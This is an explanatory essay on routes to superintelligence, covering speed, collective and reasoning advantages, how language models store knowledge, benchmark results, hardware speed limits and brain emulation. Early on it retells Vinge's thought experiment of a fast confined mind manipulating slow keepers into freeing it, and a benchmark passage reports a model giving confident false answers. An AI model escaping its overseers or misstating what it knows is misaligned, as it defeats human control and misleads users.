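# Routes to superintelligence: how hard are better reasoning, greater speed and wider knowledge?

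## In what ways could a system surpass human ability?

A superintelligence is an artificial system, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, and the company's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist. Neither is a superintelligence, because each works in a single domain.

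The idea dates from the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. His definition doesn't specify how the machine would be superior. It might think the same thoughts as a clever person, but faster. It might run as thousands of copies, draw on more science than anyone could read in a lifetime, or reach conclusions that people would miss however long they had. Engineers would obtain each of these advantages in a different way, and there is no reason to expect all the advantages to be equally hard to achieve.

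### Fast minds and strong minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) drew an early distinction between two of the ways a system could surpass human ability. He was considering whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge called this kind of superiority "weak superhumanity", meaning a mind equivalent to a human one but running faster.

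"Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. Instead of defining it, he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would ever produce a human kind of insight in a thousand years of "doggy living". Presumably it would not, though he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

The dog question makes it plausible that speed cannot make up for a missing capacity, but it assumes, rather than shows, that people are missing a capacity in the way that dogs are missing language. One could reply that people crossed some threshold when they acquired language, writing and mathematics, and that with enough time they could now follow any line of thought. The distinction between speed and capacity holds whichever view is right. Vinge also thought that most speculation about superintelligence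 pictured only the weak kind.

### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in the third chapter of the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. In Bostrom's example, a simulated brain running ten thousand times as fast as a living one could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

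A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many fields, far exceeds that of anything that exists now. Companies and academic disciplines are familiar examples of collective intelligence on a smaller scale. A collective superintelligence does best on work that its members can split into parts, do in parallel and check part by part.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. Since none exists yet, Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. The gap between chimpanzees and people is not due to speed or numbers, and neither intensive training nor a large, well-organised society has ever enabled an animal to do abstract mathematics. Bostrom also points to people who lack one specific ability, such as those with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise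 a simple tune although their minds otherwise work normally. This suggests that there may be other talents that every human lacks.

Bostrom separates a system's direct reach, meaning what it could accomplish as it stands, from its indirect reach, meaning what it could accomplish after first building something better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that the forms are good at different tasks but that any of them could eventually lead to the others, so their indirect reach is the same. Bostrom doubts that there is a definite ranking for direct reach. Speed suits long chains of steps that must be done in order, while having many minds suits work that can be divided. Quality is, "in some vague sense", the most capable form, because there may be problems so interconnected, with no step that anyone can check on its own, that neither a fast human-level mind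 nor a crowd of them could solve them.

The claim about indirect reach is weaker than it sounds, because by the same reasoning present-day humanity has that reach too, provided that people can build a superintelligence. The claim also leaves out the time and resources that the indirect route would require.

There is also some doubt whether the collective form belongs on the list. The guide compares intelligence with baking, where one can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. Having many minds looks more like a way to get results sooner, or to get better ones, than a separate form of intelligence. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try varied approaches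 in turn. The distinction is still useful when deciding how to build such a system, because buying more computers and making one chain of thought run faster are different engineering problems.

Bostrom's forms correspond to three advantages that a system might have to some degree while still falling well short of superintelligence. A system with a *speed advantage* does the thinking a person could do, but in less time. A system with an *advantage of numbers* runs as many copies that divide or repeat the work. A system with a *reasoning advantage* reaches conclusions that people would not reach even with the same information and ample time.

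### Why knowledge counts separately

The phrase "with the same information" matters because a system can also outdo people by knowing more than they do. Bostrom has no category called "knowledge superintelligence", but in the following chapter he imagines a machine that understands text about as well as a ten-year-old and reads at computer speed. Within weeks it has read the Library of Congress and knows far more than any human, though it still understands each page only as well as a child would. A system has a *knowledge advantage* when it has more facts, methods and literature available than any person can hold.

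Psychologists separate these abilities in people too. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), the dominant model of human mental abilities is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which treats fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, memory and processing speed as distinct broad abilities. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to machines. It sets out ten components, each worth ten points, with full marks for the level of a well-educated adult. One component is general knowledge, and another is "on-the-spot reasoning", which covers new problems that learned habits and scripts alone cannot solve.

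A language model can gain wide knowledge before it can reason well. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored eight out of ten for general knowledge and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5, from 2025, scored nine for knowledge and seven for reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so progress on some abilities did not bring progress on all the others.

The theory comes from a century of testing people, and abilities may not divide the same way in a machine. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that knows a hundred times more than such a person scores no higher than one that knows the same amount. The scores are good evidence that knowledge and reasoning can develop separately, but they provide little evidence of how far either has surpassed the human level.

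### A chemist with a difficult molecule

Suppose a chemist wants to make a compound that a sea sponge produces in amounts too small to test as a drug. Chemists usually work backwards, finding two simpler molecules that could join to form the compound, then still simpler ones that could form those, until a supplier sells every starting material. Each step back offers many choices, most routes fail somewhere, and testing a step takes hours or days at the bench. In this case, every route fails at the same step, closing a ring of atoms.

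With a knowledge advantage, the chemist would know that somebody closed a very similar ring decades ago, using a catalyst that has since dropped out of use, and described it in a journal that nobody in the laboratory reads. That would solve the problem immediately. If nobody has ever closed such a ring, the chemist could learn only that from the literature, however much they read.

A speed advantage would let the chemist work through a year's worth of candidate routes in an afternoon, but it would not shorten a reaction that has to stir overnight. And if the candidates are all of the kinds chemists ordinarily think of, and none of them works, a faster chemist would only find that out sooner.

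Extra copies of the chemist help because the routes are largely independent, so a thousand copies could each try a different one. They help much less once the team has settled on a route of thirty steps, because each step needs the product of the one before. A thousand copies would also produce a thousand reports that someone has to compare.

A chemist with a reasoning advantage would have the same literature as everyone else but see something in it that others would miss even if they had decades. For example, the chemist might see that a lopsided-looking molecule is really two copies of one simple piece, joined and then folded over, so that a ring that seemed hard to make forms by itself. But reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. If the answer depends on how a certain catalyst behaves at low temperatures, someone has to test it.

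A finished synthesis route, with no account of where it came from, would look much the same whether the chemist had remembered it, found it by trying ten thousand alternatives, or understood something new about the molecule. To show a reasoning advantage, we would have to know that people with the same information and plenty of time would have failed, and nobody can run that comparison over decades. The advantages in knowledge, speed and reasoning also overlap, because trying ten thousand routes, with a quick and reliable way to discard the bad ones, can achieve the same result as an insight.

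### How high is the bar?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The paper treats AGI and ASI as regions on a continuous scale, based on a theoretical measure of performance averaged over all computable tasks.

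The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because a large enough team with modern tools might build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem for them. Genewein and colleagues chose a huge group for the comparison because one AI system may itself consist of millions of copies working at once, and they wanted to avoid defining where an individual ends and a collective begins.

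That choice makes the bar usable, but a system could clear it through any of the advantages. In ten years, 20,000 experts put in 200,000 person-years of work. If the problem divides cleanly, 2,000 copies of an expert-level system, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would put in as much in one year without reasoning better than the experts. The paper concludes that it would be hard not to call millions or billions of human-level systems superintelligence if each ran orders of magnitude faster than today's. It also says that a single system working at expert level in every field, and above it in none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Its advantage over any one person would be mostly breadth of knowledge.

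A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date may be about computer chips or about a kind of thinking that has never existed.

### How developers build and use a language model

Today's leading AI systems are built around language models, which are programs that read and write text. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength or "weight". Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes on its training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

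Developers first train the network to predict text. They cut a vast collection of writing into *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, and have the network assign a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Lowering the average penalty over trillions of tokens takes more than grammar, because the last line of a worked chemistry problem, for example, is hard to predict without some chemistry. The result is a *base model*. A language model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage. To produce text, the software picks a likely next token, adds it to the passage and repeats.

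Further training turns this predictor into a system that performs tasks. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score comes from automatically checking whether the answer is correct, as it can in mathematics or programming, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have begun to match and overtake text prediction in the amount of computation they use.

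Developers can also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The network performs a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a model that has to answer at once can't work much out. Writing intermediate steps allows more calculation, because the network calculates again for each new token and can use everything already written. *Test-time compute* is the computation a system uses while answering a question, as opposed to during training. A system can also use it to generate many answers and select one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since the beginning of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from further training and test-time compute, and less from the size of the model alone.

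An *agent* is a language model that can use tools through software. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hours.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Information from a task is held in the text the model is processing and does not change the model itself, which is one reason Genewein and colleagues count continual learning among the ingredients still missing from human-level AI. An advantage of fixed weights is that they are a file, so an operator can run as many identical copies of the model as the hardware allows.

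Knowledge comes mainly from training on text prediction, while speed and the number of copies that can run depend on hardware and efficient software. Developers use reinforcement learning and test-time compute to seek better reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether these methods improve reasoning or only make models more reliable at what the base model could already do.

### What "difficult" can mean

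Bostrom uses "recalcitrance" to mean how strongly a system resists attempts to make it more intelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group guide to the fourth chapter of his book, says that growth in intelligence equals optimization power (roughly, the skilled effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot by itself show that any particular improvement is easy or hard. It also combines at least three things that can vary separately into one quantity.

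One kind of difficulty is obtaining the resources an advantage requires: computer chips, electricity, data, money and skilled staff. Running ten times as many copies of an existing model is difficult almost entirely in this way, because the operator knows what to buy.

Progress may also depend on new ideas. A model that keeps learning from its work, as an employee does, may require a method that nobody has thought of yet. More money can pay for more people to look for that method, but it can't determine when they will find it. Genewein and colleagues consider such fundamental changes of approach nearly impossible to predict, whereas forecasters can at least extrapolate the growth of computing power from past data.

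Finally, it is uncertain whether a system could reason better than the ablest humans at all. People already read, copy files and build faster chips, so there is little doubt that a machine could hold more text than a person or run in more than one place. But no one has observed general reasoning above the level of the ablest humans. Reaching it might take only more of the training that developers already do, or an idea that is easy to apply once somebody has it. There might also be little room for improvement above the human level.

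## How hard is it to know more than any person?

Language models already know more than any person, in the sense that they can answer questions in more fields than anyone could study. They gained this knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text, and developers have increased it mainly by training larger networks on more text. Developers have found it harder to get models to connect what they know, and harder still to supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

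### How a network stores facts

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou". Early in training, the network might give the right name a probability of one in ten thousand, for a penalty of 9.2. The training procedure then slightly adjusts a huge number of weights, also called *parameters*, to make the name more probable after those words. After many passages that state the fact in different wordings, the probability is close to one. Many parameters together store the fact, and the same parameters help to store other facts. The network may barely learn a fact that appears in only one or two documents.

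To measure how much a network can hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks on tokens picked at random. Random sequences have no patterns, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. They also contain a known amount of information, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A token picked from V equally likely possibilities carries log₂ V bits. If the trained network gives the right token a probability p, then anyone who has the network needs only log₂(1/p) bits to write that token down. The saving, added up over the whole dataset, is the amount stored:

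stored bits = sum over all tokens of [log₂ V − log₂(1/p)]

As the datasets grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The result depends on what the network has to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter when a network had to memorise random labels. In all this work, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a developer can make a model hold more facts by adding parameters.

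The largest model in the *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) series, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters. If each stores 2 to 3.6 bits, the model could hold 400 to 720 gigabytes, though this extrapolates from far smaller networks. The same literature review includes an estimate that a model trained on a hundred passes through Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia, would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in it.

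DeepSeek trained this model on 33 trillion tokens, so its parameters have room for about 0.17 bits per token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recording each one uncompressed takes 17 bits. Ordinary text compresses well, but not a hundredfold, so the model cannot store a full copy of its training text and has to keep what recurs. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then increasingly learned general patterns. A correct value for 2 to the power of 100 does not by itself show whether a model has memorised the number or learned to multiply.

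DeepSeek also released a smaller model, V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters and nearly as much training text. Before any further training, it correctly answered 30% of the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA Verified, against 55% for the larger V4-Pro. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, V4-Flash scored 86.9% and V4-Pro scored 87.5%. Both models may be close to the maximum possible score on the reasoning test, which would hide a real difference. But after further training, DeepSeek still found that the smaller model reasoned about as well as the larger one when given more time to think, and that it knew less, since more thinking cannot recover a fact that the parameters never stored.

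Storing more facts also doesn't proportionally increase the computation needed to run a model. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, because a small component of the network selects which groups of parameters to use.

### A lifetime of reading

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day reads 30,000 words a day, or about 660 million words over 60 years. At three quarters of a word per token, V4-Pro's training text contains about 25 trillion words, nearly 38,000 times as many.

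Other developers use similar amounts. Microsoft trained *MAI-Thinking-1* on 30 trillion tokens, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) examined a model trained on 36 trillion. Reading that much would take roughly 34,000 to 41,000 lifetimes. The training sets are less varied than their size suggests, since they include computer code, many accounts of the same facts, and text that other models generated. People also learn a great deal without reading. Even if nine tenths of the text were worthless, reading the rest would still take thousands of lifetimes.

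The comparison is between the system and one person. Tens of thousands of people, each reading different things, could cover as much, and people wrote most of the text. The system's advantage is having all this knowledge in one place, so it can use something from soil science to answer a question about contract law.

### What tests of expert knowledge measure

The company Artificial Analysis tests how much models can recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. When the test launched in November 2025, the leading models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly.

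The test also produces a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, having answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. When it didn't give a correct answer, it gave a false one more than half the time instead of saying that it didn't know. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did this only 4% of the time. LFM3 had the third-lowest rate, though it has just 1.7 billion parameters and so can't know very much. Knowing a lot and recognising the limits of one's knowledge are evidently different skills, and developers have to train for both.

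False recall makes a model's wider knowledge less valuable because false answers read just like true ones. A chemist might ask whether anyone has ever closed a certain ring of atoms, get a confident description of a reaction that nobody has run, and lose a week in the laboratory. Checking every answer avoids this but uses up some of the time that the model saved.

Humanity's Last Exam is a harder academic test, with 2,500 questions from more than 1,000 contributors. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) place the exam at the frontier of human knowledge. Each question has a short, known answer that people cannot quickly find online. In August 2026, the best result on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%. Each model had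 one attempt per question, and another language model compared its responses with the official answers.

A perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) would mean matching more than a thousand specialists, each in their own subject, but not surpassing them there, because they supplied the official answers. Some of those answers are also wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam tests reasoning as well as recall, and HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, is split evenly between the two.

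Direct comparisons with specialists are rarer. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether models could predict the results of neuroscience experiments. Each item paired a study's real abstract with a version whose findings had been altered, and the task was to pick the real one. A model's answer was the version to which it assigned the higher probability as text. The models averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists. Choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting a result from scratch, and the models in that study are now far out of date. Still, the result was an early sign that training on thousands of papers enables a model to judge how experiments in a field are likely to turn out, as well as to repeat what the papers contain.

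### Looking things up

A model can also use knowledge that isn't stored in its parameters if the text is in its *context*, which is everything it can take into account while producing an answer. The V4 models accept a million tokens of context, or about 750,000 words. The person who reads for two hours a day would need 25 days to read that much.

Long contexts used to require a great deal of computation and memory. For every token in the context, a model stores an entry, a set of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens, so the total work grows with the square of the length. DeepSeek reduced both requirements by merging these entries. Some layers of the network combine four tokens into one entry, and others combine 128. In the layers that combine four, the model uses only the 1,024 merged entries that seem most relevant, along with the most recent text. With a million tokens of context,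 DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs about a quarter of the computation per token that the company's previous model needed, and a tenth of the memory.

For larger collections, developers use *retrieval*, in which software searches a library, a database or the web for passages related to the question and adds them to the context. People can then update what a system knows without retraining it, and check an answer against its source. Genewein and colleagues describe retrieval as replacing "brittle memorization" with perfect recall from an outside store.

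Being able to look something up isn't the same as knowing it, as results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, show. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates score 65%, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with access to the web. Models with wide knowledge can make better use of what they find, but looking things up may still improve their answers to hard questions only modestly. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that a model called Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools also let it run programs, so web search accounts for only part of the difference.

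### Why had models connected so little of what they knew?

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised an enormous share of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two symptoms had a common cause and see a cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who reprinted the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), had once joked that models had probably made such discoveries and nobody had asked them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

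Some discoveries can be made by connecting findings that are already published. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described sluggish blood flow in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the fingers cold and numb, while another described how fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea.

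In the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen offered two explanations for why models had not made such discoveries. Their weights are fixed, so they cannot build on their earlier reasoning, and they run only when somebody gives them a task, whereas people often get ideas while their minds wander. Branwen proposed a program that would repeatedly pick two pieces of knowledge at random, have a model look for a link, have a second model judge the result, and add the good ideas to the store of knowledge. This would be expensive because a million ideas make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. Branwen guessed that such a system might cost 20 to 100 times as much per task as an ordinary model.

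Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that the gap is more basic. He says models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing an explanation to reason from, which is the step between the two. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with very little data that called for it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke suspected instead that nobody had yet built the right software around the models.

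Patel returned to the question in 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* episode, an interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Sanderson gave the example of a chance conversation between the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Montgomery had found a formula for the spacing of certain numbers connected with the primes, and Dyson recognised it from the physics of atomic nuclei. A model trained on both fields should not have needed the conversation. Sanderson suggested that the way models write makes such links harder for them to find, because in a passage about number theory the most likely next word comes from number theory, and a leap to nuclear physics is improbable. Patel replied that training could correct this if developers set problems that can only be solved by combining fields.

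By then a model had disproved a conjecture in geometry by connecting known ideas, and Patel admitted to "totally moving the goalpost" by then asking for interesting new problems and new concepts. AI-written proofs have since become common, so the 2023 version of the question no longer applies to mathematics, though it is still useful as evidence about the years before. GPT-4 already had wide general knowledge in 2023, so later models probably did not become able to connect ideas by knowing many more facts. Better reasoning and more extensive search are likelier causes.

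Sometimes a model's whole contribution is finding the literature. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful and purely an advantage in knowledge, but even AI specialists at first mistook it for an advantage in reasoning.

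Medicine is closer to what Patel originally had in mind. Genewein and colleagues mention Google's AI co-scientist, which looks for new uses for existing drugs. Some copies of a model propose hypotheses, and others criticise them and rank them in tournaments. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it proposed several existing drugs, some of which inhibited cancer cells in laboratory dishes. Most drugs that work in a dish fail in patients, and finding out takes years, whereas a link between two theorems is established once somebody proves it.

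### Running out of text

The amount of text that models train on has grown faster than the amount people write. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that suitable human writing will run out within this decade, a point researchers call the *data wall*. Past that point, further training on the same text improves models less and less, as *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) explains.

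Developers have responded by generating text. The simplest method is to have a model rewrite existing documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), researchers rewrote each web page as several encyclopedia-style articles and trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. This is already routine on a large scale. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of disclosed training sets, the American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of which its data supplier had generated.

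*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that text generated from scratch made worse training data than every kind of rewriting tested. It also found that varying the instructions to the rewriting model stopped helping after about 20 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a modern training set. If developers train each new model only on the output of the last, the results get worse, an effect called *model collapse*. Rare material disappears first, including the rare facts that give a model an advantage over a well-read person. Mixing in the original human text prevents most of this decline.

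Rewriting a text can help a model absorb a fact it would otherwise have met only once, but a faithful rewrite adds nothing to the original, so new knowledge has to come from elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues suggest spending extra computation to produce answers better than a model's first attempts and then training the next model on them, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero improved at chess and Go by learning from games against itself. They also suggest using simulations and records of models interacting with the world. These methods work best where something can reject wrong answers, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker. More computation cannot recover lost facts, such as the population of a medieval town whose records burned.

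Genewein and colleagues think the data wall may slow progress without stopping it. The wall hardly matters for the knowledge advantage, because a model that got no more human text would still have trained on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of reading. It matters more for developers who hope that ever larger training sets will also improve reasoning.

### What nobody has written down

Much of what experts know is not in any document. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for skill that people have but can't fully put into words, such as a surgeon's feel for the tension of a stitch. According to a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, a laboratory often has to fly in someone from the group that built a new instrument to get it working. That person can show where they kicked the machine or patched it with duct tape.

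Some of this knowledge could be written down or published but hasn't been. Laboratories rarely publish failed experiments, and companies keep their process records private. Developers could obtain such material by buying it, filming people at work or installing sensors, which would be slow and expensive but would need no new ideas. Manual skill is harder to acquire because a description of a stitch can't replace practice. A system would have to practise with a robot or in a very good simulation.

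Other facts are not yet known to anyone, such as how the chemist's untested catalyst behaves. A model can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but Genewein and colleagues point out that confirming a hypothesis about the physical world takes as long as the reactions, organisms or machines involved require.

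## How hard is it to think faster, or in many copies at once?

Once developers have a capable model, they can mostly buy more speed and more copies. The model writes faster on more or better chips, and developers can run more copies by loading the same file onto more machines. Turning the extra thinking into earlier results is harder, because much work is difficult to split up and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

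### What sets the speed of a model

A language model can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one, because each token depends on everything before it. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory and do roughly one multiplication and one addition with each. The reading usually takes much longer than the arithmetic.

Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, about as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and each parameter takes up one byte. Nvidia's B200, a widely used data-centre chip, can read about 8 trillion bytes a second:

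time per token = 50 billion bytes ÷ 8 trillion bytes per second ≈ 0.006 seconds

The chip therefore can't generate more than about 160 tokens a second for one user, however quickly it calculates. The arithmetic fills only about a 280th of the time each token takes, and the chip's calculating units are idle for the rest.

Operators use the idle time to serve many people at once. The chip reads some parameters, applies them to the next token of every user's text, and moves on to the next parameters. In principle it could serve about 280 users almost as quickly as one, but in practice users slow each other down well before that, because the chip must also read the stored entries for each user's context. In a model like V4-Pro, different tokens also need different groups of parameters, so serving more users forces the chips to read more of the full 1.6 trillion. The operator therefore has to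 choose how much speed to give up to lower the cost of each conversation.

Spreading the parameters over eight chips, which all read at the same time, raises the limit in this example to about 1,300 tokens a second. But the chips then have to exchange results at every layer, and adding chips doesn't shorten those exchanges. Cerebras avoids much of the delay by building a chip the size of a dinner plate, with memory next to the calculating units. In 2025 it reported about 3,000 tokens a second for an open model from OpenAI that uses only about 5 billion parameters per token. Each of these chips holds 44 gigabytes, so V4-Pro would need dozens of them.

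Software techniques can also speed up a model. For example, a small, fast model can guess the next few tokens, and the large model can then check all the guesses in one pass. This works because a model can process many tokens at once when the text already exists, which is also why models read so much faster than they write. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can take in several books in seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute needs 12 hours for two books of 90,000 words each, so a model that takes in both in ten seconds reads over 4,000 times as fast.

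### Is it a hundred times human speed?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagined powerful AI working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and people often quote the higher figure. Whether that figure is right depends on which human activity the AI is compared with. Leading models in 2025 typically wrote between 50 and 150 tokens a second. The table compares three writing speeds with ordinary human rates, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

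| Human activity | Words per minute | Model at 19 tokens a second | Model at 100 tokens a second | Model at 3,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 40 | 21 times as fast | 113 times | 3,400 times |
| Speaking | 150 | 6 times | 30 times | 900 times |
| Reading | 250 | 3 times | 18 times | 540 times |

The slowest speed is the average for a team of 1,000 agents that worked on a mathematical proof in 2026. The agents probably spent much of their time waiting for other programs to finish, as people do at work.

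A typical leading model is about 100 times as fast as someone typing. To be 100 times as fast as someone speaking, it would have to write about 330 tokens a second. Customers can pay to close part of that gap. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the standard version writes up to 30% faster than the previous model, and an optional fast mode, at double the price, is up to 2.5 times faster than the standard version.

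Words per minute are a crude measure of thinking, though. People do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens about a question that an expert can answer at a glance. If a model needs ten times as many words as a person to reach the same conclusion, a thirtyfold lead over speech shrinks to threefold. But a model can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a full-time employee, so over a week a thirtyfold lead becomes more than a hundredfold.

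A 100-fold speedup is a reasonable estimate for producing text, but too high as a general estimate of how much faster one agent finishes a piece of work. Going well beyond 100 requires expensive hardware or smaller models, but no new idea about intelligence.

### Emulating a brain

Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence uses a whole brain emulation, which is a simulation built from a detailed scan of a particular person's brain. An accurate emulation would reason as well as that person from the start, and running it on a faster computer would make it think faster.

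Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides the problem into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and running the simulation. Mapping has advanced furthest. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and of an adult fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly.

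A wiring map isn't enough to reproduce a brain's behaviour. Researchers have had the roundworm's map for four decades and still can't fully predict what the worm will do, partly because the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change that strength. Results for the fly are more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simplified simulation of the fly's whole brain. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding.

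An emulation wouldn't automatically be fast, either. In 2025 a team including the Allen Institute simulated a mouse cortex of about nine million neurons on Fugaku, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and each second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough, and about 10²² if the model needs more electrical detail. Today's largest supercomputers perform roughly 10¹⁸. Running the emulation 10,000 times as fast would take 10,000 times as many operations a second in either case.

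Language models have exceeded human speed without the science needed to emulate a brain. Unlike an accurate emulation, they don't guarantee human-level reasoning, but they are a far easier way to get speed alone.

### Why copies are cheap

Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and the developer still has the computers that trained it. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as writing, because it involves calculating how to adjust each parameter as well as what the model would predict. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the same amount of arithmetic would let the finished model write about 100 trillion. If we assume the training took 90 days, the same computers could write nearly 13 million tokens a second, enough for about 130,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. Writing uses chips less efficiently than training, but even a tenth as many copies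 would be 13,000, the size of a large organisation.

Copies also don't need to be taught separately. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can duplicate an AI system's memory along with its program, so one agent could spend a week getting to know a company's records, and the operator could then make a thousand copies that already know them. The operator can pause the copies, store them and restart them when there is work.

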